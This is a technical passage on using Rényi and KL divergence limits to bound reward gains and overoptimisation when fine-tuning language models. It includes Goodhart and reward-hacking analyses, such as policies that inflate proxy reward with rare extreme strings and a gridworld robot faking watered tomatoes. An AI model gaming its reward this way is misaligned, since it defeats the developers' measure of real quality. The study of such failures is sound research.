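Orders above 1 let us weaken the assumption about the reference instead. The rise in average reward equals E_ref[(w − 1)(r − r̄)], where w is the density ratio. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of w times the standard deviation of r, both under the reference. The variance of w is χ², which equals e^(D_2) − 1, so

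E_π r − r̄ ≤ σ √(e^(D_2) − 1)

Here σ is the ordinary standard deviation, and the only requirement is that the reward has finite variance under the reference. Hölder's inequality extends the argument to other orders above 1, but orders closer to 1 require higher moments of the reward to be finite.

| Order | What the reward must satisfy | Largest rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Sub-Gaussian under both policies | √(2[(1−α)σ_π² + ασ_ref²] D_α/α) |
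| 1 (KL) | Sub-Gaussian under the reference | √(2σ² KL) |
| Any α above 1 | Finite moment of order α/(α−1) under the reference | e^((α−1)D_α/α) (E_ref\|r − r̄\|^(α/(α−1)))^((α−1)/α) |
| 2 | Finite variance under the reference | σ√(e^(D_2) − 1) |
| ∞ | Finite mean under the reference | ½ e^(D_∞) E_ref\|r − r̄\| |

The bounds above order 1 need weaker assumptions, but they grow exponentially with the divergence. At 2 nats, the order-2 bound is 2.5 standard deviations and the KL bound is 2. At 8 nats, they are 55 and 4. If the reward is normally distributed, the KL bound is always smaller once the KL divergence exceeds about 1.26 nats. For smaller drifts, the order-2 bound can be slightly tighter. For example, if a developer draws two responses from the reference and keeps the better one, the order-2 bound is 0.58 standard deviations and the KL bound is 0.62.

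Developers usually measure the gain on a finite sample, and the bound on that measured gain involves Rényi divergences of order above 1 even when rewards are sub-Gaussian. Mroueh considers the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β below 1. With high probability, the measured gain exceeds √(2σ² KL) by no more than β(D_(1/β) − KL) plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The bound includes the difference between the two divergences because the theorem makes no assumption about the tails of the fine-tuned policy's rewards.

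### Heavy-tailed rewards

The KL bound fails when the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential, e^(−at), as t increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if these rewards also have a finite mean, there are policies with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

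Kwa and colleagues pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) ln(1/q_t), where q_t is the reference's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q_t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. Kwa and colleagues extend the result from reward distributions to language models, where each step just appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

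If rewards under the reference model follow Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, their variance is 3 and the probability of a reward above a large t is about 1.1/t³. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If the rewards were normal with the same variance, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.95. Raising the probability of a reward above one million to 1 in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15 under the t-distribution, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

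D_2 moves the other way, from 11.4 nats in the first case to 18.3 in the second, so a limit on D_2 would rule out both policies unless it was very loose. As the table above shows, the order α has to be above 1.5. This is because the distribution has finite moments only below order 3, so α/(α−1) must be less than 3. At orders between 1 and 1.5, the same construction drives the divergence to zero.

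*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies sub-Weibull rewards, a milder class whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) up to scale. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails, but every moment is still finite. Limiting the Rényi divergence at any order above 1 therefore keeps the average reward finite, even where a KL limit does not. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token-level attacks on the reward, higher-order penalties reduced the inflation of extreme scores and kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

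Bounding the proxy reward does not guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average can rise only by a finite amount under a KL limit, and by almost nothing when the KL divergence is near zero. If the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity under the same limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

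Their result for light tails is much more encouraging. If the gold reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's gold reward without limit.

KL is not the only cause of this problem, and switching to a higher order does not always help. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a case where the order makes no difference, in which a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. This is the filter from earlier, whose divergence is the same at every order. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward of the surviving responses falls back towards the reference's average if the error is heavy-tailed and the gold reward much lighter-tailed, but rises without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed.

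Suppose the gold reward is standard normal, the proxy reward adds an independent error with variance 3, and we keep the top 1 in 1,000 responses by proxy reward. If the error is normal, the average gold reward rises by 1.7. If the error follows the t-distribution above, the average gold reward rises by only about 0.3, while the proxy reward rises by about 15. The divergence from the reference is 6.9 nats at every order in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. High orders limit how far the proxy reward can rise for a given amount of drift, but whether the gold reward rises with it depends on the error.

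Mroueh also proves upper limits on the gain in gold reward. If the proxy never differs from the gold reward by more than ε, the limit on the gold gain from best-of-16 is the proxy limit plus about 1.6ε. If the proxy increasingly overestimates the gold reward as the policy drifts, the limit on the gold gain falls below the limit on the proxy gain. None of these upper limits guarantees that the gold reward improves.

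Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous, with an outlier that could point to a heavy tail. On 16,000 responses written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the larger model's scores again looked roughly normal. They consider the second test more relevant because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

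Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token strings that the larger model scores highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with a baseline of 0.33, and its log probability under the chat model was −1339.7. A policy that emits this string 1% of the time and otherwise copies the chat model raises average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Keeping only the best 1 in 630,000 responses would raise the reward far more for the same divergence.

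This is decent evidence that these two models do not allow the catastrophic case, but the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible strings. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and later reward models may behave differently. A model with a limited context length can read only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum. The theorem therefore applies only approximately, when the heavy-tailed pattern continues up to very large scores.

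Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that reinforcement learning will find them. They think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. Bounding the reward removes the problem, but clipping it can introduce a different error when large values matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no extra incentive to avoid huge losses.

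The assumption of independence is probably the weakest part of the light-tailed result. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the gold reward is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of gold reward, but the error is large when the gold reward is between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then mostly selects mediocre responses with large errors, and the average gold reward tends to zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains why experiments find overoptimisation even though the reward models they tested look light-tailed.

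### Best-of-n and the single extreme string

How much the choice of order matters depends on the kind of drift. It matters little for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose no two responses tie, and let u be the share of reference responses that score below a given response. Under the reference, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n u^(n−1), which is also the density ratio. Averaging its α-th power over u gives

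D_α = (1/(α−1)) ln [ n^α / (α(n−1) + 1) ]

For KL this becomes ln n − (n−1)/n, and at order ∞ it is ln n. The chi-squared divergence is (n−1)²/(2n−1). Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, these values are upper bounds when responses can tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that the KL expression, which papers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The gap can be large. If half of the reference's answers are correct and the reward only checks correctness, best-of-16 almost always returns a correct answer. Its KL divergence is then about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

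The table compares best-of-16 (without ties) to the policy that emits the extreme string 1% of the time. The caps come from the yes-or-no inequality, applied to a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ under the reference.

| Order | Best-of-16: D_α (nats) | Best-of-16: cap | Extreme string: D_α (nats) | Extreme string: cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.51 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 1 (KL) | 1.84 | 0.17 | 13.35 | 0.97 |
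| 2 | 2.11 | 0.0027 | 1330 | none |
| ∞ | 2.77 | 0.000016 | 1335 | none |

For best-of-16, the divergences are close together because no response can become more than 16 times as likely. Even when n is very large, D_∞ for best-of-n exceeds KL by less than 1 nat. The caps still differ widely, and order ∞ gives by far the tightest. That cap is nearly exact, because the top-scoring millionth of responses becomes almost 16 times as common. Swapping the policies raises the KL divergence to 12.2 nats, because best-of-16 hardly ever returns a low-scoring response.

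For average reward, KL is the better choice. If the rewards are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations. The KL bound is 1.92, the order-2 bound is 2.69, and Mroueh's bound at order ½ is 2.46. (The fine-tuned policy's rewards vary less than the reference's here, but their upper tail is just as heavy in the sub-Gaussian sense, so σ_π is no smaller than σ_ref.)

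The extreme string reverses the ranking of the orders for rare behaviours. Orders 2 and ∞ depend almost entirely on that one string, which the reference would practically never write, and they don't cap any one-in-a-million behaviour. KL does barely better. Order ½ gives a cap of 1%, which is essentially right because the policy copies the reference the other 99% of the time.

Someone who looked only at D_½ would still miss the danger. If the string had scored a million instead of 2.24, the average reward would have risen by about 10,000 while D_½ stayed at 0.01 nats. A low D_½ with an enormous D_2 indicates that training has barely changed the probability of most responses but has made a few that the reference almost never produces vastly more likely, so those few are worth finding and reading.

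## Setting a drift limit from overoptimisation experiments

The inequalities above limit how far a reward or a behaviour can move for a given amount of drift, but finding where the gold reward stops rising takes experiments. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every level of drift, so most of these experiments use a large reward model as the gold standard and train smaller proxies to imitate it.

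### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that later work builds on. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

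Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then checked that it still held for values up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small drifts.

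The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Both curves are fairly flat around the peak. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence loses 9% of the maximum gain for best-of-n and 5% for reinforcement learning, while continuing to twice the peak's KL loses 17% and 8%. The gain falls to zero at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. A low limit is therefore safer when a developer is unsure where the peak lies.

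Policy size hardly affected the KL at which gold reward peaked, although a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. Larger proxies and more preference data led to higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

The optimisation method mattered much more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to overshoot it. In principle, it could use less. If rewards are normally distributed, the best policy with a KL of 6 nats raises the average reward by 3.46 standard deviations, slightly more than the 3.27 from best-of-n at the same KL. In real training runs, much of the KL probably comes from changes that don't affect the reward. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes are possible, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially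 at low KL. They advise against using KL to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning then peaked at a higher gold reward.

They also tried adding a KL penalty. At a given KL, the gold reward was the same with or without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings, but it suggests that a developer could measure drift and stop at a limit instead of tuning a penalty.

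These experiments are good evidence that the gold reward peaks and that each optimisation method needs its own limit. The KL values are less useful today, since they come from GPT-3 models and a single gold reward model. The gold model also has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. If it does, human raters would see the decline start sooner.

### How much drift the preference data can support

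Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

Their theoretical model gives every possible response a gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A high p means that responses compared for one prompt are often candidates for another, so p is a crude measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

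σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K is the KL bound on average reward from the previous section. The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

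To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues rank √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable ones at random and returns the highest-ranked. Picking one response out of e^K causes a drift of at most K nats. When K and p√M are both large, the gain is close to σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for a fixed p this gain ends up within a factor of √2 of the limit. Noisy preference labels don't change the form of the result.

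Aouad and colleagues conclude that the drift limit K should grow like ln(pM). A lower limit wastes some of the information in the data, and a higher one risks overoptimisation. Under this rule, ten times as much data raises the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

The rule describes how the limit grows but does not set its value. With 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound stops rising at K = 13.3 nats if p = 1 and at 8.7 nats if p = 0.01. The policy constructed in the proof stops gaining much earlier, at about 6.6 and 2.0 nats respectively. Developers cannot measure p directly, and Aouad and colleagues call it a stylised quantity.

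The theory also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. It assumes an ideal proxy that equals the expected gold reward given the comparison data, and optimising such a proxy can never lower the expected gold reward. So ln(pM) marks roughly where more drift stops raising the gold reward. The later decline must come from real proxies being worse than the ideal one.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any n.

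A straight line in √ln M explained 97 to 99% of the variance in these peak rewards when the labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96% when about a third of the preferences were flipped. For the smallest proxy without noise, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. But a line in ln M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted that proxy slightly better than √ln M. In the tests, √ln M did better than ln M only for the two larger proxies. The results are therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root.

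The fits describe the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurs, so the advice on setting K comes mainly from the theory. Finding each peak also required the gold reward model, which a developer wouldn't have. The experiment increased M only by adding prompts, so it doesn't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt.

No policy in the study came from reinforcement learning. Instead, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt as the best policy under a KL penalty would, and the law held there too. But reweighting 8,192 samples can make a response at most 8,192 times as likely, which limits drift to 9.0 nats at every order, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit.

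### Why order 2 tracks reward-model error

The results so far use KL. The argument for order 2 starts with the training data for reward models, which consists of responses from the reference policy. Reward models therefore tend to be accurate for such responses but may be wrong about others.

Let δ(y) be a reward model's error on response y, and let ε be the root-mean-square error under the reference. Since w is the density ratio, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

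E_π |δ| = E_ref [w |δ|] ≤ √(E_ref w²) × ε = e^(D_2/2) ε

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) builds on this inequality. (The paper applies it to the difference in reward between two responses, because preference data reveals only differences, and its χ² includes an extra factor of ½.) The fine-tuned policy's average error is at most 2.7 times ε if D_2 is 2 nats, and at most 20 times ε if D_2 is 6 nats.

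KL gives no such guarantee. Suppose ε is 0.1, but all the error falls on a set of responses with total probability one in a million under the reference. The error on each of these is then 100. A policy that raises their total probability to 1% has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but its average error is 1.0, ten times ε. The policy's D_2 is 4.6 nats, so the inequality bounds its average error at 1.005.

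Huang and colleagues also give an example where every reward lies between 0 and 1. Half of the time, the reference gives a safe response with reward ½. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs, and otherwise gives a response with reward 0. One of the rare responses has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. However large n is, there is a substantial chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the reward model may swap their rewards.

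For n = 1,000 and a penalty strength β = 1/(2 ln n), or 0.072, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare response half of the time. If we add a χ² penalty of the same strength, the probability falls to 0.4%. Under a KL penalty, a response's density ratio can grow exponentially with its reward divided by β, but with the χ² term it grows only about linearly. A larger β would protect the KL policy in this example, but the policy would also learn less when the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no value of β makes the KL penalty competitive.

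They tested the idea by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the χ² version won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline after one pass through the data at β = 0.05, and ordinary DPO won 55.8%. After four passes at β = 0.005, the χ² version won 51.6% and ordinary DPO won 0.5%. However, at equal β the χ² version also stayed much closer to the reference in KL, so some of its advantage may come from drifting less. Comparing the methods at equal KL would help to show how much.

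### A guaranteed gain in gold reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to guarantee a minimum gain in gold reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards under the reference policy, and let z be the rise in average proxy reward, in standard deviations. They prove that

rise in gold reward ≥ (1/ρ) [ z − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ]

where the rise in gold reward is also in standard deviations. The correlation covers only outputs of the reference, so a developer could estimate it by asking people to rate a sample of them. The guarantee holds however badly the proxy behaves on outputs that the reference rarely produces, as long as the reference gives them some probability.

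Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst possible gold reward that still has correlation ρ with the proxy. This gives a sharper guarantee:

rise in gold reward ≥ ρz − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − z²)

The table applies both results to best-of-n with normally distributed proxy rewards and ρ = 0.9. The last column is the rise in gold reward if the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal. All rises are in standard deviations.

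| n | D_2 (nats) | Rise in proxy reward | Guaranteed gold rise, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gold rise, Liu and colleagues | Gold rise if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 2.11 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 2.79 | 2.07 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 3.47 | 2.34 | none | none | 2.11 |

The guaranteed rise is largest at a D_2 of about 1.5 nats and has disappeared by 3.5 nats. With a correlation of 0.7, it disappears at n = 12, where D_2 is 1.8 nats. The two guarantees always reach zero at the same point, when z² = (1 − ρ²)χ², so the sharper one guarantees a larger gain but doesn't allow more drift.

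A developer could use such a calculation to set a limit on D_2 before running any overoptimisation experiment. The limit would probably be too strict, because in the jointly normal case the gold reward keeps rising long after the guarantee stops holding.

Liu and colleagues turned their formula into a training objective and compared it with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their policies had higher worst-case rewards, as expected, since the training maximises worst-case reward. Their average reward was also higher and less variable over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. They found that this robustness depends on accurately estimating how often each policy reaches each situation.

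### Estimating χ² with a discriminator

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared χ² and KL penalties in training, and tested whether a penalty should apply to the probabilities of actions or to how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, an action is an insulin dose and the state includes the patient's glucose level. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities, but it can eventually push glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in gold reward, whichever divergence it uses.

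For a language model that answers one prompt with one response, the two kinds of penalty are the same. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the environment also affects which states those agents reach.

Visit frequencies have no simple formula, since many sequences of actions can lead to the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore estimate the ratio of visit frequencies from samples, with a neural network called a discriminator. The discriminator gives each state-action pair a score d(s, a), and training minimises

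E_π ln(1 + e^(−d)) + E_ref ln(1 + e^d)

This is the usual loss for a classifier that distinguishes the two policies' samples. At a pair that the policies visit with frequencies μ and μ_ref, the loss is smallest when e^d = μ/μ_ref, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs the log density ratio. Over the fine-tuned policy's samples, the average of e^d − 1 estimates χ² and the average of d estimates KL. Training alternates between updating the discriminator on fresh samples from both policies and updating the policy on the proxy reward minus the penalty.

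Exponentiating d makes the χ² version unstable. Laidlaw and colleagues had to clip the penalty because training without clipping crashed with numerical errors. They also dropped the highest and lowest 1% of values before averaging to estimate χ².

Trimming is reasonable in training, but it can make a measurement of drift far too low. Suppose 0.5% of a policy's outputs have a density ratio of 10,000 and the rest have a ratio close to 1. The true χ² is about 50, so D_2 is 3.9 nats. Trimming the top 1% removes all of the high-ratio outputs, and the estimate falls to about zero. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's output matched the true log ratio well in the glucose simulation, but this is weak evidence that it would be accurate for text, where the space of outputs is much larger.

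The table gives the median gold reward over five runs for each penalty type at its best strength. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows. The visit columns show the better of two versions, one counting states and the other counting state-action pairs.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
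| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

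Without a penalty, every policy performed much worse than its reference. Penalising visits worked better than penalising actions in all four simulations, and in the pandemic and glucose simulations the action penalties gave no real improvement over the reference. The choice between χ² and KL usually mattered less. The χ² penalty did clearly better in the gridworld, where a robot can stand in a sprinkler so that every tomato looks watered, but KL did slightly better in the pandemic simulation.

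The language-model experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. χ² regularisation was much easier to tune than KL. It beat the reference at every strength tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. Even at KL's best strength, one of the five runs collapsed, winning only 12% of comparisons with the reference.

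However, this experiment is weak evidence about the two divergences. It used exact output probabilities, not the discriminator, and put the penalties directly into the training loss. The KL term was k3, which gives the gradient of the swapped KL divergence when used this way. The χ² term was w + 1/w − 2, which gives half the χ² gradient plus the same swapped-KL gradient. So the experiment compared swapped KL with a mixture of swapped KL and χ². It suggests that adding a penalty on large ratios helps, but it doesn't show that χ² is better than the usual KL(π‖π_ref).

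Laidlaw and colleagues also used the gold reward to pick the best penalty strength in all five environments. A developer without a gold reward would have to guess the strength, so the wide range of strengths that worked for χ² matters more than its small lead at the best setting.

### Limits based on forgetting

Some developers may want to limit drift to preserve a model's other abilities, regardless of reward. For language models, the evidence for this approach is the correlation between KL and forgetting described earlier, which was stronger in *RL's Razor* than in *Retaining by Doing*.

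Shenfeld and colleagues also manipulated drift directly in an experiment with a small image classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The digit task was to tell whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Many ways of answering were therefore equally accurate, and the researchers could calculate which of them had the lowest KL divergence from the original classifier.

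Supervised training on those answers led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning, although ordinary supervised training had led to more. Supervised training on the outputs of a classifier already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. So for this classifier, forgetting depended on the final output distribution and not on the training algorithm. Other candidate predictors, such as the size of the weight changes, did not predict forgetting consistently.

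That is fairly strong causal evidence for a small network, but the language-model results are only correlations. They justify rerunning tests of older skills when drift is high, but they don't support a universal limit, particularly given the exceptions in *Retaining by Doing*.

Both studies measured KL(π_ref‖π), so their results cannot set a limit on KL(π‖π_ref) either, which can be small even when the first is infinite.

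### Converting a limit from one order to another

Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so keeping D_2 below 6 nats also keeps KL below 6 nats. A KL limit of 6 nats, however, can allow a far larger D_2. The policy described earlier that emits a single extreme string would pass this limit if it emitted the string 0.4% of the time, with a KL of 5.3 nats and a D_2 of about 1,329 nats.

Even for well-behaved policies, the conversion from a KL limit to a D_2 limit depends on the optimisation method. Suppose the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at a KL of 6 nats, which corresponds to n ≈ 1,100 and a D_2 of 6.3 nats. If rewards are normally distributed, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has a D_2 of twice its KL, so it would reach 12 nats at the same KL. A D_2 limit of 6.3 nats would therefore stop KL-penalised training at a KL of about 3.2 nats, roughly half the KL at which the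 gold reward peaked under best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues report drift only as KL, while Huang and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues compare penalty strengths. None of them reports the D_2 at which the gold reward peaks in reinforcement learning, so there is not yet a measured drift limit for order 2.

A developer with access to output probabilities can record the divergence at several orders during the same overoptimisation run and note its value at each order when gold reward peaks. Repeating the run with different proxies and random seeds would show how much these values vary. The order whose value varies least is the best candidate for a limit.

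## The variational formula and why every critic gives a lower bound

Checking a drift limit without output probabilities requires a formula for D_α that contains no density ratio. Variational formulas meet this requirement by writing the divergence as a maximum over functions g, called critics, that give each output a score. Putting any critic into the formula gives a value no greater than the true divergence, and the best critic gives the divergence itself.

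### The classical formula for KL

The Donsker-Varadhan formula, named after the probabilists Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, covers the KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = sup_g { E_π g − ln E_ref e^g }

Here sup is the supremum, the smallest number that no critic's value exceeds. The first term is the average score of the fine-tuned policy's outputs, and the second is the logarithm of an exponential average over the reference's outputs. A critic's value is high when it gives high scores to outputs that training has made more common. Multiplying all the scores by ten isn't enough to raise the value, because the exponential then magnifies the highest scores among the reference's outputs.

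The earlier proof of the KL bound on average reward also shows why no critic overshoots, with g in place of the scaled reward. If q_g is the reference reweighted by e^g, then

E_π g − ln E_ref e^g = E_π ln(q_g/π_ref) = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖q_g)

The critic's value therefore falls short of the true divergence by exactly KL(π‖q_g), which can't be negative.

In the bulleted-list example, the reference writes lists 10% of the time and the fine-tuned policy writes them 50% of the time. A critic that assigns 1 to a list and 0 to anything else gives a lower bound of 0.5 − ln(0.9 + 0.1e) = 0.341 nats, compared with a true KL of 0.511.

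### The Rényi version

Birrell and colleagues extended the formula to other orders. Multiplying their version by α gives the normalisation used here, in which Sreekumar and Kato (2025), in *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via Variational Expression*, also state it:

D_α(π‖π_ref) = sup_g { (α/(α−1)) ln E_π e^((α−1)g) − ln E_ref e^(αg) }

This formula holds for every positive order except 1. It is easier to read in terms of exponential averages. The exponential average of g at rate t is (1/t) ln E e^(tg), which lies between the lowest and highest scores. It approaches the ordinary average as t approaches zero and moves towards the highest score as t grows. The formula is α times the difference between the fine-tuned policy's exponential average at rate α − 1 and the reference's at rate α.

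The reference's rate is always higher by 1, so if the two policies are identical, the reference's average is at least as large as the fine-tuned policy's and no critic can give a value above zero. When the policies differ, a critic gives a positive value only if it separates their outputs well enough to outweigh the effect of the reference's higher rate.

For orders α between 0 and 1, the fine-tuned policy's rate is negative, so its lowest-scoring outputs carry the most weight. As α approaches 1, that rate goes to zero, the first term becomes E_π g, and the second becomes ln E_ref e^g, which gives the classical formula for KL(π‖π_ref). As α approaches 0, D_α/α approaches KL(π_ref‖π), and the formula divided by α approaches the classical formula for that divergence, with −g as the critic.

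Each policy appears in the formula only as the source of an average. Given outputs y_1, …, y_n from the fine-tuned policy and z_1, …, z_m from the reference, anyone can replace the two expectations with sample averages:

(α/(α−1)) ln [ (1/n) Σ_i e^((α−1)g(y_i)) ] − ln [ (1/m) Σ_j e^(αg(z_j)) ]

The critic's score is the only thing that has to be computed for each output, so an auditor who receives only text can do the calculation. With many prompts, the critic scores each prompt and response together, and the formula gives the joint divergence.

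### Proof that no critic exceeds the divergence

Take α above 1. If the fine-tuned policy can produce something that the reference cannot, D_α is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the density ratio w converts an average under the fine-tuned policy into one under the reference:

E_π e^((α−1)g) = E_ref [ w e^((α−1)g) ]

Hölder's inequality, with exponents α and α/(α−1), bounds the average of this product:

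E_ref [ w e^((α−1)g) ] ≤ (E_ref w^α)^(1/α) × (E_ref e^(αg))^((α−1)/α)

Now take logarithms and multiply both sides by α/(α−1), which is positive:

(α/(α−1)) ln E_π e^((α−1)g) ≤ (1/(α−1)) ln E_ref w^α + ln E_ref e^(αg)

The first term on the right is D_α, because E_ref w^α equals Σ π^α π_ref^(1−α). Moving the last term to the left gives the lower bound. At order 2, the inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz.

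For orders between 0 and 1, Hölder's inequality applies to the sum inside D_α instead. The exponentials of g can be inserted there because they cancel:

Σ π^α π_ref^(1−α) = Σ (π e^((α−1)g))^α (π_ref e^(αg))^(1−α) ≤ (E_π e^((α−1)g))^α (E_ref e^(αg))^(1−α)

This time the inequality gives an upper bound on the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1, which is now negative, reverses the inequality and gives a lower bound on D_α.

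This inequality is older than the formula. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) proved it in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, along with a companion formula in which the critic g is fixed and the supremum runs over distributions. They wanted to bound the probabilities of rare events when the true distribution is uncertain. Birrell and colleagues adapted their proof of the inequality, then showed that with the distributions fixed, the supremum over critics is exactly D_α.

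### The optimal critic

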